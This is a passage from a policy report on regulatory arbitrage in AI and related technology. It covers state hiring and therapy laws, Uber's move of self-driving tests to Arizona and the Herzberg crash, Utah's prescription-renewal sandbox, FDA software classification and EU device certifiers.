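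The timing in Texas suggests that enforcement mattered more to Meta than the rule itself. Texas has had a biometric law since 2009, but only the attorney general can enforce it, and the first suit under it was against Meta, in February 2022. Meta withdrew the filters three months later. However, some companies react to a law before anyone enforces it. Google had already kept a feature that matched selfies to paintings out of both states in 2018.

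Illinois's 2025 law on AI therapy produced a similar response. It bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, and bars therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions or conduct therapy with clients. The state's licensing department can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Slingshot AI, the maker of a mental health chatbot called Ash, blocked users in Illinois. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the company showed people there who downloaded the app a message calling the law misguided and urging them to write to their legislators. In the message, the company complained that general chatbots, which many people also use for emotional support, remained available. The makers of other mental health apps made no changes while they waited to see how the state would interpret the law.

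Whether this withdrawal made anyone safer depends on what people in Illinois used instead. Those who saw a licensed therapist may be better off, but those who turned to a general chatbot may have got less suitable advice, and those who got no help may be worse off still.

These companies all build the product they withhold, though several also run it as a service for the public. The clearest withdrawal by an ordinary deployer comes from the survey of New York employers. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in the city, to comply with Local Law 144. It kept its New York office and kept hiring there, giving up only the software. An employer can do this much more easily than Slingshot AI, whose whole business is the chatbot.

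The employer has people screen its New York applicants, which may be fairer or less fair than using the tool, and no law requires a bias audit of human screening. The employer still uses the tool on applicants in other cities, without the audit.

### One standard for the whole country

A deployer can also apply the strictest state's rule everywhere. Microsoft did this with privacy in 2019, when it announced that it would extend the main rights in California's new privacy law to customers throughout the United States. It presented the decision as a matter of principle, but it also had practical reasons. It had already built tools for similar rights under the GDPR, and limiting the rights to Californians would have meant working out which customers lived in California.

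AI hiring laws are harder to combine into one standard because they require different things. New York City requires an audit but doesn't forbid using a tool with a poor result. Illinois requires no audit, but it does require notice and forbids discriminatory effects. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which often opposes business regulation, cites both the Illinois rules and the criticism of New York's enforcement as signs of how complex compliance has become. To use one process in both places, an employer would have to audit the tool, publish the results, notify everybody and correct any bias. A careful employer might do most of this anyway, except publish the results, because results posted for New York can help a rejected applicant in Chicago sue.

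Vendors make a common standard more likely. Most employers lease their tools, and New York lets several employers share an audit based on their combined data. Once a vendor has arranged an audit for its New York customers, an employer elsewhere can ask for the same report at little extra cost.

In the New York study, four employers with no current opening in the city had published an audit, which is some sign of voluntary compliance. They may have hired there earlier in the year or expected to do so soon, so this is weak evidence of a national standard. The company that switched off its tools for New York jobs is a counterexample. A uniform standard makes most sense when it is difficult to treat states differently, but an employer that records the location of every job can do so easily.

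### Attorneys general, agencies and private lawsuits

Texas and Colorado both leave enforcement of their AI laws to the state attorney general, but Texas's law, in force since January 2026, demands less of private employers. It prohibits them from using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a discriminatory effect alone does not prove intent.

| Law | Who can enforce it | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
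| Texas AI law | Attorney general only | $10,000 to $12,000 per violation that can be fixed, $80,000 to $200,000 per violation that can't |
| Colorado AI law | Attorney general only | Up to $20,000 per violation |
| New York City Local Law 144 | City agency | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day |
| Illinois AI therapy law | State licensing department | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Illinois rules on AI in employment | State agency and affected people | Damages and other remedies under the state's civil rights law |
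| Illinois biometric law | Affected people | $1,000 or $5,000 per person |

Companies have paid the most under Illinois's biometric law, although the table lists larger figures for other laws. A $1,000 claim is small, but lawyers can combine the claims of a million people who used the same app, while an attorney general has to choose a few targets. Illinois limited these claims in 2024 to one recovery per person, after a court ruling had allowed a new claim for every scan. Companies have also withheld the most products because of this law, which suggests that they fear private lawsuits more than an agency's fine. The comparison is imperfect because, for some products, getting consent to scan a face is also harder than sending a notice.

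Texas, like Colorado, gives companies sixty days to fix a breach before the attorney general can go to court. This cure period can make it cheaper for a deployer to wait until it is caught. Suppose compliance costs $400,000 a year and there is a 10% chance each year that the attorney general will notice a breach. If a deployer can wait for a letter and then comply without a penalty, its expected cost in the first year is $40,000, compared with $400,000 if it complies from the start. Larger fines would not change this as long as the deployer can fix the breach in time. Colorado's exclusion of knowing violations should deter a company from waiting deliberately, if the attorney general can prove what it knew.

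State offices have been active on AI since 2025, but most of their prominent cases concern providers and the safety of chatbots:

- **Texas.** In August 2025 the attorney general opened an investigation into Meta and Character.AI for allegedly marketing chatbots as mental health tools.
- **California.** In January 2026 the attorney general ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexual images of people without their consent. His office's lawsuit against OpenAI followed in November.
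- **Kentucky.** The attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026 over harm to children.
- **Massachusetts.** The settlement with Earnest is the main exception, because the lender was using AI to make decisions about people.

These are well-known cases, and a full count could look different because settlements with small employers attract little attention and investigations are often confidential. California regulators now also focus on deployers. State civil rights rules that took effect in October 2025 specify how discrimination law applies to automated hiring, and PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes growing pressure on the state's employers.

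The cases also show that AI laws and enforcement of rules on AI don't always go together. Massachusetts won money from a deployer under general laws, while New York City barely enforced the country's best-known AI hiring law for two years. An employer that chose its locations by counting AI laws would misjudge where it was most likely to be penalized.

### Whether deployers have moved

No published study appears to have found deployers relocating because of a state or city AI law. This is weak evidence that none have, because nobody seems to have looked systematically. Colorado's law has not taken effect, and the Texas law and the Illinois employment rules have been in force for less than a year. The New York studies could not have detected a move. They were searches for audits and notices, and Wright and colleagues left out companies in states far from the city, so an employer that had closed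 its New York office would probably have dropped out of their sample.

The easy form of arbitrage, attaching remote jobs to an office outside the city, would be visible in job adverts. A researcher could compare remote jobs listed under New York and Newark before and after July 2023, separating employers that use hiring software from those that don't. If the law caused a shift, it should appear mainly among employers that use the software. But weak enforcement makes a large shift unlikely in New York, because an employer that expects no inspection has little reason to change the address on a job advert.

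## Rules tied to the place of operation: self-driving cars and state waivers

State rules for self-driving cars apply only to driving within the state, whereas Illinois's hiring rules cover Illinois applicants wherever the employer has its office. California can't punish a company for what its test cars do in Phoenix, even if the company's headquarters and engineers are in San Francisco. A company that dislikes California's conditions can therefore move its test cars to another state.

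A robotaxi service that moves away loses its local passengers, but a company that is only testing has few or no customers to lose. Regulatory arbitrage is therefore easiest during testing, when the cars are also least reliable.

### Federal standards and state permits

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) handles vehicle standards and recalls, while states decide who may drive on their roads. Self-driving software fits this division badly because it is both part of the vehicle and what does the driving.

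Federal agencies long did little to regulate that software. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that NHTSA had no safety standard for self-driving systems and only invited companies to submit a safety report. (The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, is a federal agency that investigates crashes and makes recommendations but not rules.) Sixteen companies had submitted a report, while 62 held the testing permits that California required. Twenty-one states had no rules on testing.

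Federal law matters more when a company changes the vehicle itself. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel, but federal standards assume manual controls. *Elon Musk's Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads* (Curry, 2026) reports that Tesla was testing the Cybercab in Austin in July 2026, when new federal rules that could make such cars easier to deploy were expected. Federal recalls also apply in every state. Waymo recalled its software nationwide in December 2025 after its robotaxis drove past stopped school buses in Austin. A company can avoid permit conditions by choosing a lenient state, but it is still subject to NHTSA.

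### Uber's dispute with California

Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco on 14 December 2016, with technicians in the front seats. It had no testing permit, and the same day California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered it to "cease the operations" until it had one, as Fortune's *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reports.

Uber argued that California's permit rules did not apply to its cars. The state defined an autonomous vehicle as one equipped to drive without a person actively controlling or monitoring it. In *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, Levandowski said on Uber's behalf that its cars could not yet drive that way, and that Tesla's Autopilot, which also needed a watchful driver, required no permit. He denied that Uber was looking for a loophole. The comparison with Tesla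 had some merit, but the permit was designed for tests with an attentive person on board. If having such a person on board had exempted a car, few of the 20 companies that already held permits would have needed one.

The permit cost only $150, and the state said it could issue one in under 72 hours, according to The Drive's *California DMV Revokes Registrations for Autonomous Uber Fleet*. Permit holders had to report crashes to the state, and Claims Journal's *Uber Launches Self-Driving Cars on Streets of San Francisco* (2016) suggests that avoiding this requirement arguably gave Uber a competitive advantage. Uber also objected on principle, warning in its launch announcement that complex rules could slow innovation and praising Pittsburgh, Arizona, Nevada and Florida as "pro technology".

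A week after the launch, the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars because Uber had not marked them as test vehicles. The DMV's director also offered to speed up a permit application, KQED reported, but Uber declined. The next morning, Uber's cars left for Arizona by truck, according to *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State* (Kokalitcheva, 2016).

Arizona advertised its lighter rules. On the day the cars left, the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) listed among the state's attractions that it required no special permits. Governor Doug Ducey said Arizona welcomed Uber "with open arms and wide open roads", and contrasted this with California's "more bureaucracy and more regulation" (WGBH, 2018).

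Uber's move to Arizona is one of the clearest documented cases of regulatory arbitrage by an AI deployer. The company moved the same cars, for the same purpose, a day after a regulator acted. But California's rules were not what first brought Uber to Arizona. The company had announced a partnership with the University of Arizona in 2015, and emails that 12 News obtained show that it was about to start testing in Phoenix in August 2016, four months before the dispute.

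In March 2017 Uber took the $150 permit and brought its cars back to California (Fortune, 2017). Over the following year it tested about 20 cars there, according to Automotive Fleet's *Uber Ends Autonomous Car Testing in California* (2018). Its base in Tempe, Arizona, had 40. By then Uber was complying with California's stricter rules while doing more of its testing in Arizona, where the rules were more lenient.

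### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the Tempe cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. The NTSB reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras.

The car was travelling at the 45 mph speed limit when its sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It could not predict that a pedestrian away from a crossing might be about to cross. When it detected that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds remained, too little time to stop within the braking limits that Uber had set. Uber had also designed the system not to brake hard when doing so could only soften a crash, not prevent it, and relied on the operator to take over.

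The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her distraction as the probable cause.

Uber's management had removed several protections against such a lapse:

- It switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during self-driving tests, because the two radar systems could interfere with each other.
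- In autumn 2017 it cut the crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars.
- It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. When it did look, between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking its phone rule.
- It had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, with methamphetamine in her blood, and "insufficient oversight" of testing by Arizona's transport department. Arizona required only that someone, inside or outside the car, could direct it if necessary. Seventeen days before the crash, the governor issued an order that also required a written statement for cars with nobody inside. Uber filed nothing because its cars always had an operator.

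### What stricter rules would have changed

The crash could still have happened if Arizona had copied California's permit. California required earlier tests in controlled conditions and a trained operator who controlled or actively monitored the car. Uber met California's conditions for a year under the same management. It already trained its operators for at least three weeks, including practice with dummies that stepped into the road, and banned phones. None of the California conditions that the NTSB describes required a second operator, working automatic brakes or regular checks of the video.

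Pennsylvania's later guidance, published in July 2018, addresses the failures in Tempe more directly. State officials told the NTSB that the crash had strongly influenced it. A company that wants to test above 25 mph must put a second person in the front or give a lone operator enhanced training. It must also explain how it will deal with inattention. The permit is voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state had obtained one by 2019, after officials sent every application back for more information. If a reviewer had asked Uber in 2017 how it would keep a lone operator's eyes on the road, the company might have kept the second operator.

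A review can still fail if nobody later checks whether the company follows its rules. Uber's written rules prohibited what its operator did, so an official reading them would have found little wrong. Random inspections of the recordings would have been more useful. Uber itself counted 18 offenders, so even a small sample might have revealed the problem.

Stricter rules in Arizona might also have kept some of the cars out of the state. Herzberg would probably have been safer, but Uber would have taken the same software and management to another city's roads. Moving a risk from one state to another reduces the total risk only if the new place has fewer people on the roads or better supervision.

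Arizona suspended Uber eight days after the crash but let other companies keep testing (WAER, 2018). By November 2019, Arizona still had not changed its rules for cars with an operator, and the NTSB recommended an application process with expert review. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 in Pittsburgh, where it had its self-driving headquarters. It had a Pennsylvania permit, put two people in each car and set its own speed limit of 25 mph.

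### Where driverless cars run in 2026

Driverless cars now carry paying passengers in both strict and lenient states. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, reached 14 cities in September 2026 when it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Tesla runs driverless cars in Texas. Amazon's Zoox has carried passengers in Las Vegas and San Francisco.

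The terms of a Nevada permit can vary widely. On 19 August, Popa (2026) reported in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* that the state had limited Tesla to 10 cars at no more than 45 mph. Two days later, the Nevada Department of Business & Industry announced in *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) that Tesla could run up to 5,000 cars in its first year, subject to conditions. Waymo and Aviari could each run up to 1,000.

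The three states with the longest records ask for different things:

| State | To run without a driver | State crash reports |
|---|---|---|
| California | One DMV permit for testing and another for public use, plus approval from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers | Companies testing cars report any crash with damage or injury within ten days |
| Texas | Since May 2026, a DMV authorisation for commercial services, based largely on the company's own certification | Ordinary crash rules; apparently no special public report |
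| Arizona | A written statement that the car meets basic conditions, and a plan for dealing with police and emergency crews | Ordinary crash rules; apparently no special public report |

The Texas requirement is new. When Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, the state required no permit and barred cities from making their own rules. The Texas DMV can now suspend a company that endangers the public.

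California's permits let it act quickly. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the state's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, it said, the company had withheld footage of the dragging. Within days Cruise halted its driverless cars in every state, so California's decision in effect protected people in Texas and Arizona too. Cruise resumed autonomous driving in 2024, with safety drivers, starting in Phoenix.

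### Demand, weather and maps

A robotaxi company has reasons besides regulation to prefer Phoenix. The streets are wide, and it rarely rains or snows, so cameras and laser sensors work better. Arizona's transport department mentioned the state's "favorable climate" when it welcomed Uber, though the phrase may also have referred to the business climate.

Mapping also gives a company a reason to stay where it started. Uber's test cars could drive themselves only on routes the company had already mapped. Once a company has mapped a city and built depots there, adding a suburb costs less than starting again in another state. A lenient rule that attracts a company's first cars can therefore still affect where it operates long after other states have relaxed their rules.

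Waymo's record suggests that demand matters more than strict permit rules to a company that can meet them. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in 2020 and did not charge for them in San Francisco until 2023. It has kept expanding in California since then. In August 2026 the state's utilities commission cleared it to enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). Three of the five areas where it added coverage in October were in California (Lambert, 2026, in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

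Tesla's record suggests that the rules had more influence. Its shareholder report for the end of 2025 described driverless service in Austin but safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉申请内华达州Robotaxi运营许可* (2026), a Chinese report on its Nevada application. Both places have mild weather and plenty of customers, so weather and demand don't explain the difference well. A likelier reason is that California requires a separate permit to remove the driver, although Tesla also has its headquarters and a factory in Austin and may know those roads better. The same article lists climate, regulation and demand as attractions of the southern and tourist cities that Tesla is targeting.

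New York has far more taxi customers than Phoenix, but state law required a person at the wheel, and in February 2026 the governor dropped a plan to loosen that requirement. Companies can work around a demanding permit in a large market, but an outright ban forces them to go elsewhere.

### What crash data can show

NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of self-driving cars in every state since 2021, so crashes in Texas and Arizona are counted even without a special state report. However, the federal data don't include the miles driven in each state. A company with 50 crashes in California and 20 in Texas may just drive more in California. Companies can also ask to keep details confidential, as Tesla did with its descriptions of crashes.

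Even when crash counts are adjusted for mileage, comparisons between states are unreliable if the counts are small. Suppose robotaxis drive 10 million miles in each of two states and have 10 injury crashes in the first and 15 in the second. The second state's rate is 50% higher, but if the true risk were identical, a gap at least that large would still appear about 42% of the time. Deaths are even rarer than injury crashes. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet as safe as the average driver would have about one death over that distance.

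Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers is easier. Waymo's researchers found that the company's cars, over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo has an interest in that result, though it published its methods. The result is about Waymo's cars and is weak evidence on whether California's permits work better than Arizona's lack of them, because Waymo operates under both.

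The shared software also makes it harder to compare states. If questions from California's regulators lead Waymo to fix a fault, the fix also reaches its cars in Phoenix. California and Arizona could then have equal crash rates because California's stricter rules had worked. A permit also doesn't prevent every crash. The NTSB is investigating one in which a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, California. The student reported minor injuries.

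State reporting rules can even distort what companies do. California also made companies report each year how often an operator or the system switched off self-driving mode. Critics cited by the NTSB pointed out that a company could improve its figures by letting the software continue in riskier situations. In 2019 the NTSB found no comprehensive study of whether any state's rules improved safety. Researchers could use Texas's new authorisation to do one, by comparing companies' crash rates there before and after May 2026 with the same companies' rates in states that didn't change their rules.

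### Utah's supervised waivers

Arizona attracted Uber by imposing almost no requirements, whereas Utah makes agreements with individual AI companies. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can agree to relax state rules for a company that wants to try a product on the public. An agreement lasts up to a year, can be extended once, and can include lower fines or time to fix a breach. Texas's AI law created a similar programme that allows up to three years. Both programmes are regulatory sandboxes, and because they cover use on real people, deployers can join as well as providers.

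Utah's best-known agreement is with Doctronic, a company that offers medical advice through a chatbot. In a trial announced in January 2026, its AI renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions without a doctor approving each one. The agreement sets limits:

- The patient must be in Utah, and the AI can only renew a medicine that a clinician has already prescribed.
- It covers about 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse, drugs for attention disorders and injections.
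- Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI proceeds alone.
- The company carries malpractice insurance for the AI's decisions.

The review can reliably detect only fairly common errors. If the AI makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of renewals, the doctors have about a 92% chance of seeing at least one in 250 renewals. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance falls to 22%. An error that rare could still harm many people if the service expanded to millions of renewals, and finding it would depend on later checks and on reports from patients and pharmacists.

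At launch, the main evidence of accuracy came from Doctronic, which reported that its AI's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, or all but four. Planning urgent care is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug, where the danger is a side effect or a new illness that the patient doesn't mention.

The head of the American Medical Association warned that using AI without a doctor's input poses serious risks to patients. Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued that AI should not renew prescriptions on its own. Both objections concern the waiver itself, so better supervision would not fully answer them. Supporters reply that patients also come to harm when they run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment. The trial could settle part of this disagreement if it compared patients who used the AI with similar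 patients who renewed through a clinic, and counted missed doses and hospital visits in both groups. (Whether such software also needs approval as a medical device is a separate, federal question.)

### When a lenient place produces knowledge

Arizona learned very little from Uber's driving in Tempe, although the company learned a great deal. The state had an oversight committee but required no application and no special reports. Most of what other states learned came from a federal investigation after someone died. Utah's agreement, by contrast, requires a company to show its results to the authority that relaxed the rules, so officials can stop the trial before errors accumulate.

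The idea of a regulatory sandbox came from clinical trials. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* traces it to a proposal by the British government's chief scientific adviser, which the UK's financial regulator put into practice in 2016. Drug trials have a comparison group, a measure of success chosen in advance and a rule for stopping early, but many sandboxes lack some or all of these. The paper notes that there is little empirical research on whether sandboxes work. Studies have linked financial sandboxes to more venture investment, but this doesn't show that customers are safer.

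Publishing results matters as much as collecting them. If Utah's doctors find that the AI handles one class of medicine badly and only Doctronic hears of it, a competitor may repeat the mistake in Texas. Utah has already turned some of its findings into general rules. After its office studied mental health chatbots, the state passed a law in 2025 that requires them to disclose that they are AI and restricts the sale of users' data.

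### Choosing among Europe's sandboxes

The EU's AI Act requires each member country to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others, and originally set a deadline of August 2026. Some predict that providers will shop among these sandboxes because national authorities interpret the Act differently. A recruitment software company might apply to the country whose officials take the narrowest view of what counts as a high-risk system, then cite their guidance in other countries.

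Such a company would gain less than Uber did in Arizona. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* explains that authorities cannot relax the Act's rules inside a sandbox, and that a product isn't presumed to comply because the company took part. Companies also worry about exposing confidential information to a regulator. The paper suggests that many may find sandboxes unattractive and use the ordinary route to market, which would leave little demand for a lenient sandbox.

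The larger gain is protection from fines. A participant that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the Act for breaches during the test, although it remains liable for harm. An authority that agrees to vague plans and seldom checks them would therefore offer a period of safety from fines, then issue a report that other countries' authorities must take into account.

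The sandboxes are too new to show whether companies choose them this way. Large numbers of applications from companies with no staff or customers in a country would be some evidence that they are seeking leniency, but a short queue, officials who work in English or better technical staff could also explain the applications. If the authorities publish how often they reject plans or stop tests, those rates would help to separate these explanations.

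## Rules tied to the product: medical devices

A company that sells diagnostic software to American hospitals answers to the FDA whichever state it is based in, because the rules apply to the product. Makers can still influence which legal category their software falls into, and in Europe they can also choose who certifies it. Hospitals and other deployers usually have neither choice.

### When software counts as a medical device

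Under US law, a product's purpose makes it a medical device. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers products "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in treating or preventing disease. Software that meets it can reach the market by three main routes:

- **510(k) clearance.** The maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. It doesn't have to run a new trial on patients.
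- **De Novo.** The maker of a new kind of device with low or moderate risk has to show independently that it is safe and effective.
- **Premarket approval.** This is the most demanding route, for the riskiest devices, and normally requires clinical trials.

Nearly all AI devices have taken the first route, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025). On that route, gaps in evidence can pass from one product to the next, as *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) points out. If the first product had thin evidence, the second only has to match it, and the third only has to match the second.

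In 2016 Congress took some software out of the definition altogether. One exclusion is for clinical decision support, meaning software that advises clinicians. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software has to meet:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or continuous signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as a lab result or a treatment guideline.
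3. It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient, and doesn't replace the professional's judgment.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

A program that reads a cardiologist's report of an irregular heartbeat and ranks the treatment options can therefore avoid FDA review, but it would be a device if it analysed the heart trace directly. A maker can sometimes change how its software is classified by having a doctor enter a finding that the software could have extracted.

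The FDA relaxed its reading of these conditions in January 2026. Since 2022 it had treated software as a device if the software gave a clinician a single answer instead of a list of options. It now says it does not intend to enforce the rules where only one answer is clinically appropriate. It would not enforce them against a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts. But it would still regulate one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours, partly because a doctor would have little time to check the reasoning.

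Under this policy, called enforcement discretion, the product is still legally a device, but its maker knows in advance that the regulator won't act. In their commentary *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), Gonzalez and Newberger, two lawyers who advise device companies, note that the FDA can withdraw the policy whenever it chooses. They support lighter rules for low-risk software but ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a risk score that hasn't been properly validated could mislead a doctor. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts that critics of the 2022 policy, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that it imposed conditions Congress never wrote.

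A second exclusion covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA has reversed its position on whether blood pressure estimates can qualify. It had sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a fitness wristband maker, because the band estimated blood pressure, which the agency considered "inherently associated" with diagnosing disease regardless of the company's marketing. Under the 2026 policy, a non-invasive wristband can report blood pressure as a wellness feature if the maker has validated the values and makes no medical claims.

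Gonzalez and Newberger also describe the FDA treating companies unevenly. Apple, Garmin and Google had long sold watches with heart monitors that the agency did not regulate. The two lawyers recall that smaller, more cautious companies asked about similar products and were told that theirs were medical devices. A company could therefore face stricter rules because it had asked. The lawyers represent such companies and give no count of cases, but their account shows that having a single national regulator doesn't guarantee even enforcement.

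### One chatbot, five descriptions

Suppose a company builds a chatbot that talks to people about their mood. The company can describe and sell the same underlying model in several ways.

| Stated purpose | Likely treatment by the FDA |
|---|---|
| Helps users relax and manage stress | Wellness product, so no review |
| Tracks sleep and exercise, which may help people live well with anxiety | Wellness product, so no review |
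| Helps treat an anxiety disorder | Medical device |
| Ranks treatment options for a therapist and gives its reasons | Not a device if it meets all four conditions |
| Suggests a diagnosis directly to the user | Medical device, though the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules if the risk is low |

The words matter a great deal, but the company can't rely on them alone. A product loses its wellness status if its interface or functions include treatment guidance, even when its advertising mentions only stress. It must also be low-risk, and the FDA's examples of safe stress products include an app that plays soothing music. A chatbot that answers a suicidal user carries more risk, and the agency could reasonably decide that the wellness policy doesn't cover it. Relabelling is therefore lawful arbitrage only if the product's behaviour matches the new label.

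Companies are choosing how to describe their products with these lines in mind. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools in medicine are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to administrative work until the agency clarifies its requirements. By the time of that report, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices containing AI, but none that used generative AI. Woebot Health had tried to build a regulated therapy chatbot, but it shut down its app in June 2025. Its founder largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements.

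General chatbots avoid medical device rules because their makers don't sell them as treatment, but people use them that way anyway. An expert told an FDA advisory committee about a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used large language models said they had used one for mental health. The same expert said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. A rule based on the maker's intended use can leave the most widely used product with the least oversight.

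In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might review generative AI. The paper would sort products by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong answer could do. It also suggested a competence test based on how doctors train, sit exams and work under supervision, according to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026). The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that groups representing healthcare organisations asked the agency to hold the tools' makers responsible for safety and performance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two-part risk test but insisted that the agency apply it only to software that meets the legal definition of a device.

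In the meantime, a pilot programme called TEMPO lets some companies collect data on real patients without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The programme resembles a regulatory sandbox, and a company in it does not have to complete a full review before saying openly that it treats illness.

### What federal approval does to state law

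Federal approval can protect a device maker from state law. In 1996 a doctor inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter in Charles Riegel's coronary artery beyond the pressure limit on its label, and it burst. Riegel and his wife sued under New York law, alleging faulty design and labelling. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court ruled against them 8–1. Congress had barred states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from federal ones or add to them. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, and the court held that a jury verdict against its design would have been an additional state requirement. Patients can still sue if a maker broke the federal rules.

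This protection mostly doesn't extend to AI devices, because few of them have premarket approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had allowed claims over a pacemaker part with 510(k) clearance, because the FDA grants that clearance to products equivalent to older ones and sets few specific safety requirements for them. The court noted that premarket approval took about 1,200 hours of review, compared with 20 hours for a 510(k). A maker that takes the lighter route saves time and money but can still be sued in every state, which should make a lenient category less attractive.

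States also keep control of medical practice. They license doctors, and the FDA may not interfere with a doctor's decision to use a lawfully marketed device on a patient. Illinois's limits on AI therapy would presumably apply to a chatbot whether or not the FDA considers it a device. Utah, by contrast, relaxed its practice rules for an AI system in its prescription trial.

Software that does a doctor's job is harder to classify as either a product or a medical practitioner. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that legal experts have questioned the FDA's authority over such devices and warned of confusion between regulators. The FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says it doesn't address whether its ideas would need new legal powers.

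Software used by health insurers can escape both federal device rules and state insurance rules. A program that helps decide whether to pay for an operation can affect a patient as much as one that recommends the operation, but Congress excluded software for claims and benefit decisions from the definition of a device. Some states have set their own rules, including California, which since January 2025 has required a licensed clinician, not an algorithm alone, to decide whether care is medically necessary. But federal law exempts health plans that employers fund themselves from most state insurance rules, and those plans cover a majority of workers with employer insurance. Two Californians with the same illness can therefore have different protection, even if their health plans use the same algorithm, depending on who funds the plan.

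A product can also go unregulated in practice because nobody enforces the rules for its category. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model came into wide use without FDA clearance. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a study in which it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Under the FDA's current policy, software for such urgent decisions is a medical device. The agency doesn't appear to have taken public action against the model, so hospitals had to discover its weaknesses themselves.

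Colorado's AI law may create another gap. It exempts FDA-regulated devices, but it is unclear whether the exemption covers products that are legally devices but that the FDA has announced it won't police. If it does, neither the FDA nor Colorado would check those products.

### Europe's competing certifiers

In Europe, makers of the lowest-risk devices declare themselves that they comply. For most other devices, a notified body has to assess the maker's quality system and technical file before the product can carry the CE mark. The maker chooses and pays the body, which can be in any EU country but must be designated for that type of device. One certificate allows the device to be sold throughout the EU. A hospital in Lisbon can buy a Danish company's software, certified by a German body, without prior approval from a Portuguese official.

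A maker can therefore change certifiers without moving an office or giving up a customer, which makes choosing an overseer easier here than in any of the systems described so far. A maker that is free to keep applying can also get a dangerous device approved even when every certifier is fairly careful. Suppose each certifier has a 5% chance of wrongly approving the device, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 10 certifiers would approve it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 certifiers, it is about 92%.

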